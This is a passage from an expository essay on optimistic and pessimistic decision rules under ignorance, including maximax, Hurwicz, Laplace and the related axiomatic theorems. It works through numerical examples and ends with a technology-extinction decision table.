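# Maximax and other optimistic decision rules under high risk and uncertain probabilities

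## The rules and the choices they apply to

Maximax is a rule from decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose when the result depends partly on things they do not control. Someone who follows it chooses the option with the best possible outcome, regardless of how likely that outcome is or how bad the option's other outcomes are. Economists and statisticians set out the rule's main rivals around 1950 for situations in which the probabilities are unknown, and textbooks have mostly treated maximax as the optimistic extreme. Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, repeats an earlier judgement that the rule reflects "wishful thinking", although he adds that life would probably be duller if nobody followed it.

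That judgement may be too harsh for some choices and too mild for others, and telling them apart takes a little vocabulary.

### Options, states and what the chooser knows

An option is something the chooser can do. A state is one way the world may turn out, and an outcome is what results from an option and a state together. In Hansson's running example, a traveller either packs an umbrella or leaves it at home, and it either rains or stays dry. If the traveller leaves the umbrella and it rains, the outcome is soaked clothes and a light suitcase. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the chooser. Hansson assigns 15 to carrying the umbrella in any weather, 0 to getting soaked, and 18 to staying dry with a light suitcase.

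How the traveller should use these numbers depends on what she knows about the weather. In a choice under risk, the chooser knows the probabilities of the outcomes, as in a bet on a fair coin. Under ambiguity, she knows only a range for the probabilities, like a homeowner deciding whether to buy earthquake insurance when geologists put the chance of a major quake between 5 and 20 per cent. Under ignorance, she knows the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities, like a game-show winner packing for a holiday at a secret destination.

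Authors use these words differently. Hansson calls the middle case "uncertainty", while Luce and Raiffa, in their influential 1957 textbook, used that word for the complete absence of probabilities. Even a coin toss for a penny counts as "risk" in this technical sense, which does not imply danger. "High risk" means a large probability of a very bad outcome.

A person can have some information and still be deciding under ignorance. *Individual Decision Under Ignorance*, a chapter from a textbook on practical reasoning, gives three examples from a student election: there was no poll, too few students answered the poll, or one candidate's supporters falsified it. In the last case, the voter has figures but also good reason to ignore them. In all three, she knows that any probability she wrote down would be unreliable. If she were instead confident that her candidate would lose, she would be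 making a probability judgement.

The standard rule for choices under risk is to maximise expected utility. The decision-maker multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. If the chance of rain is 0.1, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, against 15 for packing it. If the chance is 0.5, leaving it has an expected utility of only 9, and the traveller should pack it. The usual defence of the rule is based on long-run results. Over thousands of road journeys, a policy with fewer expected deaths will almost certainly produce fewer actual deaths. Hansson points out that this defence does not apply to rare or unique decisions, and that no number of other decisions can average out an event such as a nuclear war. The rule also needs probabilities, which are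 available under risk but not under ignorance. The other rules are attempts to choose without them.

### The rules on one table

Suppose a chooser faces three options and can distinguish three states, good, middling and bad. The entries are utilities.

| Option | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | −80 |
| B | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| C | 20 | 15 | 10 |

No option here is at least as good as another in every state and better in at least one, so the principle of dominance cannot help to choose between them.

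Maximax selects A because its best outcome, 100, is higher than the other options' best outcomes, 60 and 20. Maximin compares the options by their worst outcomes and selects the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that is C, which never yields less than 10. Leximax breaks ties in maximax by comparing the tied options' second-best outcomes, then their third-best, and so on. Leximin breaks ties in maximin the same way, working up from the worst outcomes. All four rules need only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, not numerical values.

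The Hurwicz criterion lies between the extremes. The chooser fixes an optimism weight *w* between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

*w* × (best utility) + (1 − *w*) × (worst utility).

A weight of 1 gives maximax and a weight of 0 gives maximin. In the table, A scores 180*w* − 80, B scores 80*w* − 20 and C scores 10*w* + 10. C has the highest score when *w* is below 3/7, B when it is between 3/7 and 3/5, and A when it is above 3/5, with ties at the two boundaries. Many authors, including Hansson, instead use α for the weight on the worst case, so a high α means pessimism. The two conventions are easy to confuse. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) attaches α to the worst case in the sentence that introduces it and to the best case in the formula that follows.

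Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret across the states is smallest. An option's regret in a state is the difference between its payoff and the highest payoff any option gives in that state. In the good state the highest payoff is 100, so B has a regret of 40 and C a regret of 80. Because the probabilities are unknown, the Laplace rule treats all states as equally probable and selects the option with the highest average payoff.

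| Option | Best | Worst | Average at equal probabilities | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −80 | 6.7 | 90 |
| B | 60 | −20 | 26.7 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 15 | 80 |

Both of these rules lead to B, but the same table can show a weakness in each. The Laplace rule depends on how the chooser divides up the possibilities. If she splits the bad state into three and gives all five states equal probability, C comes out ahead, with 13 against 8 for B. If she splits the good state into three instead, A comes out ahead, with 44 against 40 for B. The options are the same in both cases. Minimax regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose a fourth option pays 200 in the good state and −500 in the other two. Its largest regret is 540, so nobody following the rule would take it, but it raises the benchmark in the good state to 200. The largest regrets of A, B and C become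 100, 140 and 180, so the chooser must switch from B to A.

Any of the three options can have the highest expected utility, depending on the probabilities. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for good, middling and bad, A is best; with 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, C is best. The Laplace rule is expected utility with the probabilities assumed to be equal.

Maximax and maximin avoid these troubles by ignoring almost everything in the table. Another of Hansson's examples, a choice between three methods of storing nuclear waste, shows the drawback. The first method has a utility of −1 if the rock stays stable and −100 if a geological catastrophe or a human intrusion occurs. The second has a utility of 0 with stable rock, −700 after a catastrophe and −900 after an intrusion. The third is worse than both with stable rock. A maximaxer chooses the second method, accepting a possible loss of 900 instead of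 100 to gain one unit in the best case. Under the Hurwicz criterion, only an optimism weight above 800/801 would lead to the same choice. Maximax is therefore much more extreme than strong optimism, because any improvement in the best case, however small, outweighs any deterioration in the rest.

### Where the rules came from

Von Neumann first proposed maximin as a strategy against an intelligent opponent, who can be expected to do his worst. Wald (1950) applied the idea to statistics, where the unknown is a fact about the world rather than an opponent's choice. He thought that minimising the greatest expected loss seemed, in general, a reasonable solution when prior probabilities do not exist or the experimenter does not know them. The change of setting weakens the original argument for maximin, because an enemy has a motive to bring about the state that hurts the chooser most and the weather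 does not. A literal defence of maximax would seem to require a motive to help the chooser, which the weather also lacks.

Savage (1972) argued that Wald's rule, which makes the worst payoff as good as possible, was untenable when applied to plain payoffs. His example is a person who is about to climb a ladder and wonders whether it is defective. Throwing it away and buying another loses 1 unit in either state. Using it gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Under Wald's rule, the person throws the ladder away whatever the tests suggest, because any fallible test leaves a fall possible. Measuring losses as regret, which Savage introduced in 1951, avoids this. Without a test, the largest regret is 2 for throwing the ladder away and 9 for using it. If a free test errs one time in ten in either direction, using the ladder only if it passes has an expected regret of 0.9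 if the ladder is defective and 0.2 if it is sound, so the regret rule favours relying on the test. Savage found regret acceptable chiefly where the largest possible loss was small compared with what other serious options put at stake. Wald and Savage also allowed the chooser to pick an option by a random device, which the A, B, C figures leave out.

Leonid Hurwicz proposed his weighted average in a discussion paper of February 1951. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he was more interested in the whole class of rules that depend only on the best and worst cases, and in which assumptions commit a chooser to that class. The economist G. L. S. Shackle had already put forward much the same idea in 1949. Also in 1951, Milnor's *Games Against Nature* compared several of the criteria by the axioms they satisfy. The Laplace rule is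 far older. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, find it implicit in the probability calculations of Pascal and Fermat and explicit in Jacob Bernoulli, Bayes and Laplace. Maximax had no comparable champion and entered the literature mostly as the special case of Hurwicz's rule that gives the worst case no weight.

### Three things called optimism

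People may choose A over B and C for different reasons, only one of which involves maximax.

Someone may choose A because she believes the good state is likely. If she puts its probability at 0.6 and splits the rest equally between the other two states, she should take A on ordinary expected-utility grounds. Her optimism is a belief about the world that evidence can support or refute.

People may choose a gamble because they like a wide spread of possible outcomes. Some prefer a fair coin toss for £100 or nothing to a certain £50, even though they agree about the odds with those who take the £50. Expected utility theory represents this preference in the utilities it assigns to money. If a person's utility for money grew with the square of the amount, the certain £50 would have a utility of 2,500 and the toss an average utility of 5,000. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli supposed the opposite, that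 extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot, which makes people cautious about the same gamble. A taste for spread can affect choices even when every probability is known. The utilities in the A, B, C table are supposed to include it already.

Or they may lack probabilities and give extra weight to the best case. This is the optimism of the Hurwicz criterion and, at its limit, of maximax. It is tempting to read an optimism weight of 0.8 as a disguised belief that the good state has a probability of 0.8, and in the table the two are indeed hard to tell apart, because every option does best in the good state and worst in the bad one. Add the mirror image of A, an option that pays −80 in the good state, 0 in the middling one and 100 in the bad one. With a weight of 0.8 the Hurwicz criterion gives A and its mirror image the same score, 64. A person who believed that the good state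 had a probability of 0.8 and the bad state 0.2 would value A at 64 and the mirror image at −44. A belief attaches to a state of the world, and has to stay put when the chooser turns from one option to the next. The optimism weight attaches to whichever state happens to suit the option under consideration. (Rules for ambiguity apply a similar weight to the highest and lowest expected utility that an option could have.)

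This makes the weight harder to defend than a belief or a taste. Evidence about the states cannot support it, because the chooser is assumed to have none that bears on their probabilities, and it is not a liking for gambles as such. Some teaching texts nevertheless recommend maximax for particular settings. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) suggest it for people exposed to large upsides, such as those who work with intellectual property or social networks. The advice is plausible if a failed patent costs little and a successful one pays a great deal, but that reasoning depends on the cost of failure, which maximax ignores.

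*Individual Decision Under Ignorance* makes that condition explicit. It prescribes maximin for "painful" choices, in which all the outcomes are bad to some degree and the aim is to limit the harm, and maximax for choices in which the agent "can't lose" because even the worst outcome largely achieves the goal. This distinction is intuitive, but the utilities alone don't determine which kind of choice an agent faces. Adding 100 to every entry in the A, B, C table makes all the payoffs positive, yet every rule described above still leads to the same option. Calling a choice safe therefore requires further information, such as a goal the chooser must reach or a loss from which there is no recovery. The distinction also leaves open when, if ever, someone who has no probabilities may give the best case the most weight in the highest-stakes choices, where the option that offers it can also end in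 disaster.

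## Which assumptions lead to a rule that looks only at the best or worst case

Around 1950, economists and mathematicians began to write down conditions that any reasonable choice under ignorance might have to meet, and to work out which rules meet them. Their approach offers one way to judge whether a chooser without probabilities may favour the best case. A few conditions that look mild imply that only an option's best and worst outcomes can count. Further conditions, which are much easier to dispute, are needed to arrive at maximax, maximin or something in between.

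### Why the middle drops out

Below, (0, 0, 10) stands for an option that pays 0 in the first and second states and 10 in the third. Arrow and Hurwicz based their theorem on four conditions, which Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates in roughly this form:

- *Ordering*: the chooser ranks the options consistently. If *a* is at least as good as *b*, and *b* at least as good as *c*, then *a* is at least as good as *c*, and adding or removing other options does not change how two options compare.
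- *Weak dominance*: an option that pays at least as much as another in every state is at least as good overall, and one that pays more in every state is better.
- *Symmetry*: the labels of the states do not matter, so (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good.
- *Duplication*: splitting a state in two, with every option paying the same in both parts as it paid before, does not change the ranking.

The most important assumption is that duplicating a state, by splitting it into several with the same outcomes, should not change the choice. The game-show winner packing for a secret destination could list the possible weather as "hot" and "cold", or as "hot", "cold with snow" and "cold without snow". If snow does not change the outcome of any packing choice, the longer list gives her no new reason to take a coat. Maskin thinks that this condition captures complete ignorance better than any other. Arrow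 and Hurwicz likewise saw the absence of a fixed list of states as the main difference between their approach and theories of subjective probability, in which probabilities express a person's own degrees of belief. They argued that such theories can represent complete ignorance only by giving every state the same probability.

Write *M*(*a*) for the highest utility that option *a* yields in any state and *m*(*a*) for the lowest. According to the theorem, any ranking that meets the four conditions has the form

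*a* ≽ *b* if and only if (*M*(*a*), *m*(*a*)) ≽* (*M*(*b*), *m*(*b*)),

where ≽ means "at least as good as" and ≽* is some ranking of pairs of numbers. Raising one number never makes a pair worse, and raising both makes it better. Two options with the same best and the same worst outcome are therefore equally good, whatever happens in between.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* works through the three-state case in general terms, and this case is enough to show the whole idea. In a numerical example, the aim is to show that (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) are equally good.

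1. Compare (0, 0, 10) with (10, 10, 0). Each of these options pays the same in the first state as in the second, so by duplication the chooser can merge those two states. The comparison becomes (0, 10) against (10, 0).
2. By symmetry, (0, 10) and (10, 0) are equally good. Splitting the merged state again makes (0, 0, 10) and (10, 10, 0) equally good.
3. By symmetry, (10, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 10) are equally good, because they differ only in the labels of the states.
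4. By ordering, (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) are equally good.
5. Any option (0, *x*, 10) with *x* between 0 and 10 pays at least as much as (0, 0, 10) in every state and at most as much as (0, 10, 10). By weak dominance it ranks between two equally good options, so it is exactly as good as they are.

The same steps work for any number of states. With a hundred states, an option that pays 10 in one state and 0 in the other ninety-nine is as good as an option that pays 10 in ninety-nine and 0 in one. Complete ignorance rules out judging ninety-nine states more likely than one, since the ninety-nine might be a single state divided into finer descriptions. Many people will still find the result absurd, because it is hard not to make that judgement of probability.

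The theorem does not settle how to trade the best case against the worst. Maximax, maximin and every Hurwicz rule meet the four conditions, and so does a rule that compares best outcomes first and uses worst outcomes to break ties. (If all the options share the same worst outcome, only their best outcomes can separate them.)

*A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) does without even states, describing each option only by the set of outcomes it could have. Apart from consistency when the menu of options shrinks, it needs one condition. If every outcome of one option is at least as good as every outcome of another, and both options then acquire the same additional outcome, the first must still be at least as good as the second. For example, {10} is at least as good as {5, 10}, so after adding 0 to both,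 {0, 10} is at least as good as {0, 5, 10}. Similarly, {0, 5} is at least as good as {0}, so after adding 10 to both, {0, 5, 10} is at least as good as {0, 10}. Therefore {0, 10} and {0, 5, 10} are equally good, so the 5 makes no difference.

Ben Larbi and colleagues also consider a strict version, in which an option whose outcomes are all better must remain strictly better after the same outcome is added to both options. Maximax fails this condition because it prefers an outcome of 5 to an outcome of 3 but ranks {5, 10} and {3, 10} as equal. Maximin also fails, for example when the added outcome is 0. Hurwicz rules pass if the optimism weight is strictly between 0 and 1, and so does the rule that compares best outcomes and breaks ties by the worst. The strict condition is therefore an argument against pure maximax, but a chooser can meet it by adding a tie-breaker, which changes the ranking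 only when the best outcomes are equal. Pattanaik, Xu and Bossert (2000), in *Choice under complete uncertainty*, had earlier given axioms for four rules, which they offered as alternatives to using only the best or only the worst outcome.

### From two numbers to one weight

Milnor found that adding two conditions, linearity and continuity, narrows the class down to the Hurwicz criterion. Linearity means that multiplying all the utilities in a problem by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, doesn't change the choice. Continuity means that if one option beats another throughout a series of problems whose payoffs approach a limit, it cannot be worse than the other at the limit.

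Maskin gives the derivation, which is short. Take an option whose best outcome is 10 and whose worst is 0, and ask which guaranteed payoff would be exactly as good. Dominance places the answer between 0 and 10, and continuity ensures that there is one. Suppose it is 4. Every option with a spread between its extremes is a stretched and shifted copy of this one. To turn extremes of 10 and 0 into 100 and −80, which are the extremes of option A in the earlier table, multiply by 18 and subtract 80. By linearity the equivalent guaranteed payoff is 4 × 18 − 80 = −8. In general it is

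*m* + *w*(*M* − *m*) = *wM* + (1 − *w*)*m*,

with *w* = 0.4 in this example. Since higher guaranteed payoffs are better, the chooser ranks options by their Hurwicz scores. The conditions allow any answer from 0 to 10 to the opening question, so they give no support to one optimism weight over another.

Linearity requires a person to use the same weights in two different problems whenever their payoffs have the same pattern on different scales. This is a stronger assumption than that the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. Someone who gives the best case a weight of 0.9 when choosing a film and 0.1 when choosing a reactor design violates linearity, but she need not violate any of the four original conditions. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* notes that the weights in a rule of this class may change with the best and worst utilities.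 Being more cautious when the stakes are higher seems sensible, and only linearity forbids it. The derivation is therefore a poor reason to apply an optimist's weight for small gambles to large ones.

Continuity also excludes an improved version of maximax, which breaks ties in the best case by the worst case, while admitting the cruder version that leaves those ties unbroken. Under the improved rule, (10 + 1/*n*, 0) beats (10, 5) for every *n* because its best outcome is slightly higher. At the limit, the best outcomes tie and (10, 0) loses to (10, 5). Maskin shows that without continuity, the chooser still takes only options that some Hurwicz rule ranks highest, but she is free to break ties among them.

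### What mixtures have against optimism

Milnor's argument for maximin uses a different condition, convexity. It requires that if two options are equally good, choosing between them by a fair coin toss is at least as good as either. In each state, the toss is worth the average of the two options' payoffs.

The options (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good by symmetry, and their even mixture is (5, 5). A Hurwicz rule scores each original option 10*w* and the mixture 5, so any optimism weight above 1/2 ranks the mixture lower and violates convexity. Weights of 1/2 or less pass this test. To exclude them, Milnor needed a third state in which both options yield 0. The options (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0) each score 10*w*, while their mixture, (0, 5, 5), scores only 5*w*. The mixture is worse for every positive weight, so only a weight of 0, which is maximin, satisfies convexity. This result does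 not require linearity, which Maskin's account of the theorem replaces with convexity.

The two-state example is a problem for maximax. Someone who uses the rule values (10, 0) and (0, 10) at 10 each, but values a coin toss between them at 5. She would give up 4 units to avoid the toss, although it can only give her one of two options she considers equally good. She could reply by counting the coin as part of the unknown state. There are then four states, and the toss yields 10 in two of them and 0 in the other two, so its best outcome is again 10. But this reply requires her to disregard a probability she knows.

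A better defence of optimism is that convexity assumes a liking for hedges. The mixture (5, 5) guarantees a middling payoff, and someone who cares mainly about the best case has no reason to want that guarantee. Suppose the condition were reversed, so that a mixture could never be better than the options in it. The options (10, 10, 0) and (10, 0, 10) each score 10*w*, and their mixture, (10, 5, 5), scores 5 + 5*w*, which is higher for every weight below 1. Only maximax would then remain among the Hurwicz rules. The pessimism of maximin therefore comes from the attitude to hedging that convexity assumes, and ignorance of the probabilities is compatible with either attitude.

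### Leximax and the neglect of distances

The utilities in these proofs usually come from a person's preferences between lotteries with known probabilities. Maskin thought it a bit odd to rely on axioms about probabilities in a theory meant for people who have none, so in the second half of his paper he assumed ordinality, under which the choice depends only on how the outcomes rank, not on the size of their utilities. He kept ordering and symmetry, but replaced weak dominance with strict dominance, the principle that an option at least as good in every state and better in one must be preferred. He also replaced duplication with the requirement that adding a state in which all the options have the same outcome should not affect the choice. If outcomes come in infinitely many grades, only leximin and leximax meet all these conditions.

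An example shows why no compromise is possible. Suppose a wide option, (10, 0), and a narrow one, (6, 4), were equally good. Then by ordinality (10, 0) would also be as good as (7, 5), because the four payoffs come in the same order. That would make (7, 5) and (6, 4) equally good, although the first pays more in both states. So the chooser must prefer either the wide option or the narrow one. Whichever she prefers, by ordinality she must have the same preference whenever the payoffs come in this order, including between (10, 0) and (9.9, 9.8).

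Suppose she prefers wide options. She then prefers (10, 0, 0) to (9.6, 9.5, 0), because the third state gives 0 either way and she can ignore it. She also prefers (9.6, 9.5, 0) to (9.6, 9.2, 9.1), because she can ignore the first state. And (9.6, 9.2, 9.1) is better than (9, 9, 9) in every state. So she prefers (10, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9), and with more states she would accept any number of large losses for a slightly better best case. If two options have equal best outcomes, she relabels the states so that these outcomes fall in the same state, sets them aside and compares the rest, which is the leximax rule. The same argument with the preference reversed leads a chooser who prefers narrow options to leximin. Maskin's own proof is less direct and uses the theory of collective choice. He treats each state as a person and each outcome as that person's welfare, then applies a theorem by the economists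 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers about fair ways of ranking social arrangements.

To exclude leximax, Maskin had to add a condition he called weak pessimism. It requires that in at least one problem the chooser rejects an option whose best outcome is higher than that of the option she takes. One such problem is enough, because ordinality extends the choice to every problem with the same pattern. He used weak pessimism again in a characterisation of plain maximin that does not assume convexity. Maximax meets all the other conditions of that theorem, so in both theorems the pessimistic rule is selected over the optimistic one only because Maskin added an assumption for that purpose.

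This gives leximax as much support as leximin, but that is not much. Almost everyone would choose (9, 8) over (10, −1,000) at least once, which satisfies weak pessimism. Almost everyone would also choose (1,000,000, 0) over (2, 1) at least once, which is enough to exclude leximin. Someone who makes both choices violates ordinality, but her choices seem right. She can know that one outcome is far worse than another without knowing which state will occur, and in a high-risk choice that may be the most important thing she knows. If linearity and continuity replace ordinality, Maskin's remaining conditions lead to the Laplace rule, which gives equal weight to every state. Leximin and leximax are therefore extreme because they ignore how far apart the outcomes are.

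### The clash with strict dominance

*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* concludes that no rule confined to best and worst cases, the class covered by the Arrow-Hurwicz theorem, can satisfy strict dominance. Suppose two medicines both fail against the first of three possible diseases and both cure the third, but only one of them cures the second. With 0 for failure and 10 for a cure, their outcomes are (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10). By the proof above they are equally good, yet the medicine with outcomes (0, 10, 10) is never worse and is better if the patient has the second disease. This is a serious defect in maximax, but it is no reason to prefer maximin or any Hurwicz compromise, since they share it.

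Replacing maximax with leximax repairs the defect but violates duplication. Leximax ranks (10, 5) above (4, 10) because the best outcomes tie and 5 is greater than 4. If the second state is split in two, the options become (10, 5, 5) and (4, 10, 10). The second-best outcomes are then 5 and 10, so the ranking reverses. Such reversals happen only when the best outcomes tie. Maskin also formulated a weaker duplication condition, which applies only when no outcome of one option ties with an outcome of another. Both leximax and leximin satisfy it.

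Another repair is to delete all dominated options and apply maximax to the rest. The chooser then prefers (0, 10, 10) to (0, 0, 10), as she should. But she still ranks each of them equal to (10, 10, 0), which neither dominates nor is dominated by either, so her ranking violates the ordering condition. That may be acceptable to someone who mainly wants to avoid taking the worse medicine.

*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* proposes ranking an option's utilities from worst to best and taking their weighted average, with a weight for each rank. An optimist facing three states might use weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The first medicine then scores 7 and the second 9. Such a rule satisfies strict dominance as long as all the weights are positive. Maximax does not meet this condition because it gives every rank but the highest a weight of zero, although a chooser can come as close to it as she likes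 with positive weights.

However, the axioms offered for this generalised rule have a flaw. Under one of them, Summation, if *a* is as good as *b* and *c* is as good as *d*, then *a* + *c* is as good as *b* + *d*. By symmetry, (10, 0) is as good as (0, 10). Adding (10, 0) to both makes (20, 0) as good as (10, 10), which is possible only if the best and worst outcomes have equal weights. As stated, then, the axioms lead back to the Laplace rule. The proof only adds options that rank the states in the same order, so limiting Summation to such options would let the rule give the best outcome more weight again.

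### Gustafsson's defence of the Laplace rule

If every rule that ignores the middle outcomes violates strict dominance, the Laplace rule may be worth reconsidering. Sinn (1980) argued for assigning equal probabilities under complete ignorance, because Savage's theory requires people to form subjective probabilities but doesn't specify which ones. Milnor derived the Laplace rule from ordering, symmetry, dominance and the condition that a bonus the chooser would receive in one state whatever she did should not affect her choice. Maximax violates this last condition. It ranks (10, 0) above (0, 9), but after adding 5 to both options in the second state, it ranks (0, 14) above (10, 5). A tie-breaking rule can't prevent this reversal, because neither comparison involves a tie.

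The standard complaint about the Laplace rule is that its verdicts depend on how the chooser divides up the states. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that this complaint proves too much. He shows that no rule can meet five conditions at once: transitivity, strict dominance, indifference to splitting states, indifference to adding options, and a form of symmetry that covers only swaps between two states. His proof starts with (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are equally good by symmetry. Splitting the second state gives (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). He then adds a third option, (2, 2, 1), which is as good as (1, 2, 2), again by symmetry. By transitivity, (2, 2, 1) is as good as (2, 1, 1), even though (2, 2, 1) dominates (2, 1, 1). The contradiction resembles the one about the medicines, but this one does not assume that the chooser can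 rank every pair of options.

Every rule for choice under ignorance therefore breaks at least one of the five conditions. Most of the entries below come from Gustafsson, but those for maximax, leximax and the version that deletes dominated options follow from the examples above.

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Maximax, maximin and other Hurwicz rules | Strict dominance |
| Leximax and leximin | Indifference to splitting |
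| Laplace rule | Indifference to splitting |
| Minimax regret | Strict dominance; indifference to added options |
| Maximax after deleting dominated options | Transitivity |

Gustafsson finds the other four conditions compelling and concludes that any plausible rule must be sensitive to splitting. He is answering the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had treated that sensitivity as a decisive objection to the Laplace rule. The reply works against anyone who accepts strict dominance, and it rules out maximax. It is less effective against leximax, which is less sensitive to splitting than the Laplace rule. In Gustafsson's own example, the options are (8, 2) and (1, 7), with averages of 5 and 4. Splitting the second state gives (8, 2, 2) and (1, 7, 7), with averages of 4 and 5, so the Laplace rule reverses its ranking even though neither comparison is a tie. Leximax and leximin both rank the first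 option higher before and after the split, but they have the drawback of ignoring how large the differences are, which is why their ranking stays the same.

The Laplace rule would avoid the problem if there were one correct list of states. Gustafsson suggests counting two states as distinct if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. He treats outcomes as different unless rationality requires indifference between them. He considers all possible options because a list based only on the available ones would change whenever a new option appeared. He concedes that his proposal would probably produce an enormous number of states, and he leaves the matter open.

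### Schwarz's case against every rule for ignorance

Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, draws a broader conclusion: "All rules for decision-making under ignorance are terrible." He doubts that anyone is ever unable to assign at least vague probabilities, and he thinks the failure of these rules helps explain why people always can.

In his example, two people walking in a park find a discarded plastic bag that seems to contain something. One offers the other a bet. The second person loses a penny if the bag contains a red tetrahedron marked "R.H.S." in green, and wins a million pounds if it does not. Under maximin she must refuse. A maximaxer would accept and almost certainly be a million pounds richer. But she would also accept the reverse bet, in which she wins a penny if the tetrahedron is there and loses a million pounds if it is not, because the best outcome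 of accepting is a penny and the best outcome of refusing is nothing. Intermediate optimism weights give the right answer in both cases but the wrong answer in others. With a weight of 0.6, and treating pounds as units of utility, a Hurwicz chooser would risk £900 to win £1,000 if the tetrahedron is there, since 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 900 = 240.

A defender of these rules can answer that they are for people who don't know how probable the outcomes are, while everyone in the park knows that such a tetrahedron is extremely improbable. That answer is fair, but it leaves very few choices to which the rules apply. Schwarz's explanation also has a gap, because the lack of a good way to choose without probabilities does not show that people always have them.

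His second example targets Gustafsson's list of states. Someone has seen a thousand ravens, all black, and can bet £1 at no cost on the next one being black or on its being some other colour. There are many more ways for a raven not to be black than to be black, and Gustafsson's proposal seems to count each as a separate state. If all these states are equally probable, she should bet against black. Maximax does only slightly better. Both bets have a best outcome of £1, so a maximaxer is indifferent between them, regardless of the thousand black ravens she has seen.

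Schwarz admits that he has not proved his general claim. Philosophers have disputed several of Gustafsson's five conditions. Lara Buchak has argued that people who are averse to risk need not obey strict dominance, and Amartya Sen has argued that polite people may reasonably change their choice when another option appears. Schwarz replies that the five conditions would still be incompatible for an agent who cared only about immediate pleasure, and who therefore could not appeal to risk aversion or politeness. He also concedes that one version of the Laplace rule, based on a suggestion by the philosopher Roger White, looks acceptable. It gives two states equal probability only when the evidence is neutral between them. Schwarz thinks this is no longer a rule for ignorance, because the chooser first adopts degrees of belief and then acts on them. Maximax cannot be saved in the same way, because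 its optimism is not a belief about the states.

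## When every option can end in the same disaster

Maximax has its strongest formal support in choices where every option could end in the same disaster. Suppose a society can develop a dangerous technology fast, develop it slowly, or abstain. Going fast could kill everyone, but humanity could die out even if the society abstains, because of a plague, an asteroid, or a rival that builds the technology anyway. In the table, 0 stands for extinction. In the hopeless state, humanity dies out whatever the society does.

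| Option | Favourable | Difficult | Hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | 80 | 25 | 0 |
| Abstain | 30 | 30 | 0 |

### From a shared worst case to maximax

Maximin ranks the three options as equal because each has a worst outcome of 0. It also ranks Fast equal to a wasteful version of Fast that yields 50 in the favourable state and 0 in the others. That is hard to accept, since *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that choices should respect dominance. A chooser who starts from maximin therefore needs a way to break ties.

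The Hurwicz criterion provides one. The options score 100*w*, 80*w* and 30*w*, so any positive optimism weight puts Fast first, Slow second and Abstain last, exactly as maximax does. The utility of extinction makes no difference to this. If all options have the same worst utility *m*, the scores of two options *a* and *b* differ by

[*wM*(*a*) + (1 − *w*)*m*] − [*wM*(*b*) + (1 − *w*)*m*] = *w*[*M*(*a*) − *M*(*b*)],

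which is positive whenever *a* has the better best outcome. Someone who gives the best case a weight of 1 per cent and the worst case 99 per cent makes the same choice as a maximaxer.

The result extends to every rule covered by the Arrow-Hurwicz theorem. None of these rules ranks an option lower for having a better best outcome, so none can rank Abstain above Fast when their worst outcomes tie. They can at most rank the two equally, as maximin does.

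Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINthenMAX Decision Model*, reaches the same point starting from a pessimistic rule. His rule compares worst outcomes first and uses best outcomes only to break ties. Whenever a refinement of maximin that satisfies weak dominance, symmetry and duplication breaks a tie, his rule breaks it in the same direction. One of the four rules of Pattanaik and colleagues is of this kind. *Note on Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu's "Choice under complete uncertainty"* (2002) found that two of the four violate one of the axioms used to characterise them, and proposed a fix.

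One of Nehama's examples makes this use of the best case look sensible. Two people want to meet at one of four places along a street, and the second knows only that the first will go to one end or the other. Because she may miss him wherever she goes, and missing him is equally bad everywhere, maximin ranks all four places equally, including the two in the middle, where she is certain to miss him. Nehama's rule sends her to whichever end she likes better, and she has no reason to think he is more likely to be at one end than the other. Nehama adds that players should be expected to use any information they have that could support a belief.

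### Disasters that no choice can affect

In the table, the worst outcomes tie only because of the hopeless state, where the decision makes no difference. Without that state, the worst outcomes are 0 for Fast, 25 for Slow and 30 for Abstain. A very cautious Hurwicz chooser, with an optimism weight of 0.05, then scores the options 5, 27.75 and 30 and abstains. If she puts the hopeless state back, the scores become 5, 4 and 1.5, and she goes fast. She switches from the most cautious option to the most reckless one because she has learned that an unstoppable asteroid is possible, although it would be equally fatal whatever she chose. This violates Maskin's requirement that adding a state in which all the options have the same outcome should not matter.

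Likewise, if all the options share the same best outcome, every Hurwicz rule with a weight below 1 ranks them as maximin does. And if each option could end either in extinction or in the same wonderful future, every rule covered by the Arrow-Hurwicz theorem ranks them as equal. This is a serious problem for the argument, because someone who refuses to exclude extinction after abstaining, however remote it seems, can hardly exclude a stroke of luck after abstaining that leads to the best future, and so maximax doesn't help them choose either.

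A defender can reply that the dangers often differ between options. Going fast might cause a fatal accident, while abstaining might leave people helpless against a plague that the technology would have stopped. In that case there is no common state to remove, and the worst outcomes still tie.

### Leximin can break the tie the other way

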